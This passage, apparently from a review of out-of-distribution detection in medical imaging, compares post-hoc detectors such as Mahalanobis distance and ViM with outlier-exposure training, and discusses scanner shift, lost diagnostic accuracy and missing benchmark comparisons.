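*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how probable a scan's features are. On a set of 3D scans, the flow reached an AUROC of 84.6%, compared with 80.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 80.7% for ViM, but its FPR95 was still 67.7%.

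Medical foundation models, which learn from large collections of medical images and captions, haven't solved the problem of unseen diseases either. Islam and colleagues' detector uses such models without further training. It compares a scan, at several layers of the model, with descriptions of the known conditions. It then adds the visual features and measures the Mahalanobis distance from ordinary scans. On unseen chest findings, the detector scored 66.4% with UniMedCLIP and 57.3% with BioMedCLIP.

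The two chest X-ray collections in that test overlapped enough that the researchers had to remove duplicates, so the detector probably had few differences in equipment to rely on. On brain scans, the same method separated healthy people from patients with tumours almost perfectly, but the two groups came from different datasets, and the detector may have succeeded partly by recognising the dataset.

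### The argument against training with outliers

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes the more basic objection that a classifier's features may leave out whatever distinguishes a new class, as in the earlier example of the broken rib. The researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%.

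Outlier exposure addresses this problem by giving the network a reason to learn other features, but the researchers argue that features which reveal one kind of outlier often fail on another. They trained a classifier of keyboards and porcupines with a reject class of cups and skyscrapers. It could reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines and keyboards. The mice were animals, but the researchers measured similarity by the class names.

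They also tested standard outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, using TIN-597 as the auxiliary set. Detection improved on most of the six sets of unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits. Accuracy on the known classes fell, and the loss of more than 10% under covariate shift, mentioned earlier, came from this experiment. The shifted images included the same kinds of object from other collections, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog.

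The best reply to the first part of the argument is that training on chosen outliers can be useful to a hospital even if it doesn't guarantee detection of every possible outlier. In Roy and colleagues' dermatology study, training on some rare diseases improved detection of others. The critics accept that a reject class can work if its examples share some structure and represent the cases the system will encounter. Rare diseases photographed in the same clinics come closer to meeting this condition than a random collection of objects does.

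The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, though the experiment may overstate it. Two of the covariate-shift test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain ImageNet pictures, and so does TIN-597, so the network may have learned to treat the look of ImageNet pictures as a sign of an outlier. But this can't explain a loss on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. The critics also trained with outliers from the start, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned a finished classifier and saw almost no loss on ordinary test images. It is unknown whether fine-tuning also protects accuracy under covariate shift, and the critics tested no medical images.

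### Moving the model to a new scanner

A new scanner produces this kind of shift. If the training outliers came from another hospital that already used the new model of scanner, the network may even have learned to treat that scanner's images as outliers.

Gutbrod and colleagues think images from an unfamiliar scanner may be worth flagging. If so, outlier exposure could be defended here, because lower accuracy does little harm as long as the system flags the scans it would get wrong.

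For example, suppose the new scanner produces 1,000 scans of known conditions. The original classifier accepts them all and diagnoses 900 correctly. A version trained with outliers would diagnose only 800 correctly if it accepted them all, but it flags 300 scans, including 150 of its 200 errors. It diagnoses 650 of the remaining 700 correctly, or 93%, which is slightly better than the original 90%, but doctors have 300 more scans to read. If the 300 flagged scans included only 50 of the errors, accuracy on the accepted scans would fall to 79%. A developer therefore needs to measure both the share of scans flagged and the accuracy on the rest, using labelled scans from the new machine.

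Detectors trained without outliers can also reject scans from a new scanner. On OpenMIBOOD's brain scans, ViM separated ordinary scans from those with covariate shift (an unfamiliar scanner or a different type of MRI) with an AUROC of 98.8%. It would probably flag most of these shifted scans, but unlike outlier exposure it wouldn't change the diagnoses. A developer who wants to train with outliers can also leave the diagnoses unchanged by keeping the original classifier and using a second network only to flag scans.

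### The comparison that is missing

Only a few medical studies have compared training on real outliers with post-hoc detectors on the same images, and their results differ. Mahalanobis distance, a post-hoc detector, did better than training on a few thousand photographs in Wollek and colleagues' tests, but worse than training on images of rare diseases in Roy and colleagues' study. In a non-medical study of apple leaves, Shah compared both approaches using separate outliers for validation.

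Most of the newer medical studies, including OpenMIBOOD and the comparisons by Wagner, Yue, Islam and their colleagues, test no network trained by outlier exposure. In OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues justify their focus on post-hoc detectors partly by noting that, on the OpenOOD benchmark, these did no worse than methods with extra training. But OpenOOD consists of everyday images, and their own main finding is that such results don't carry over to medicine.

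No study of human medicine appears to have compared several auxiliary outlier sets with current feature-based detectors on unseen diseases while also measuring diagnostic accuracy on a new scanner. OpenMIBOOD's tissue slides could support part of this comparison, because they include seven near-OOD groups. A researcher could train on three, validate on one and test on the other three. The test set should include the cell type that comes from the same scanner and institution as the ID data, because a detector can't recognise it by the equipment.
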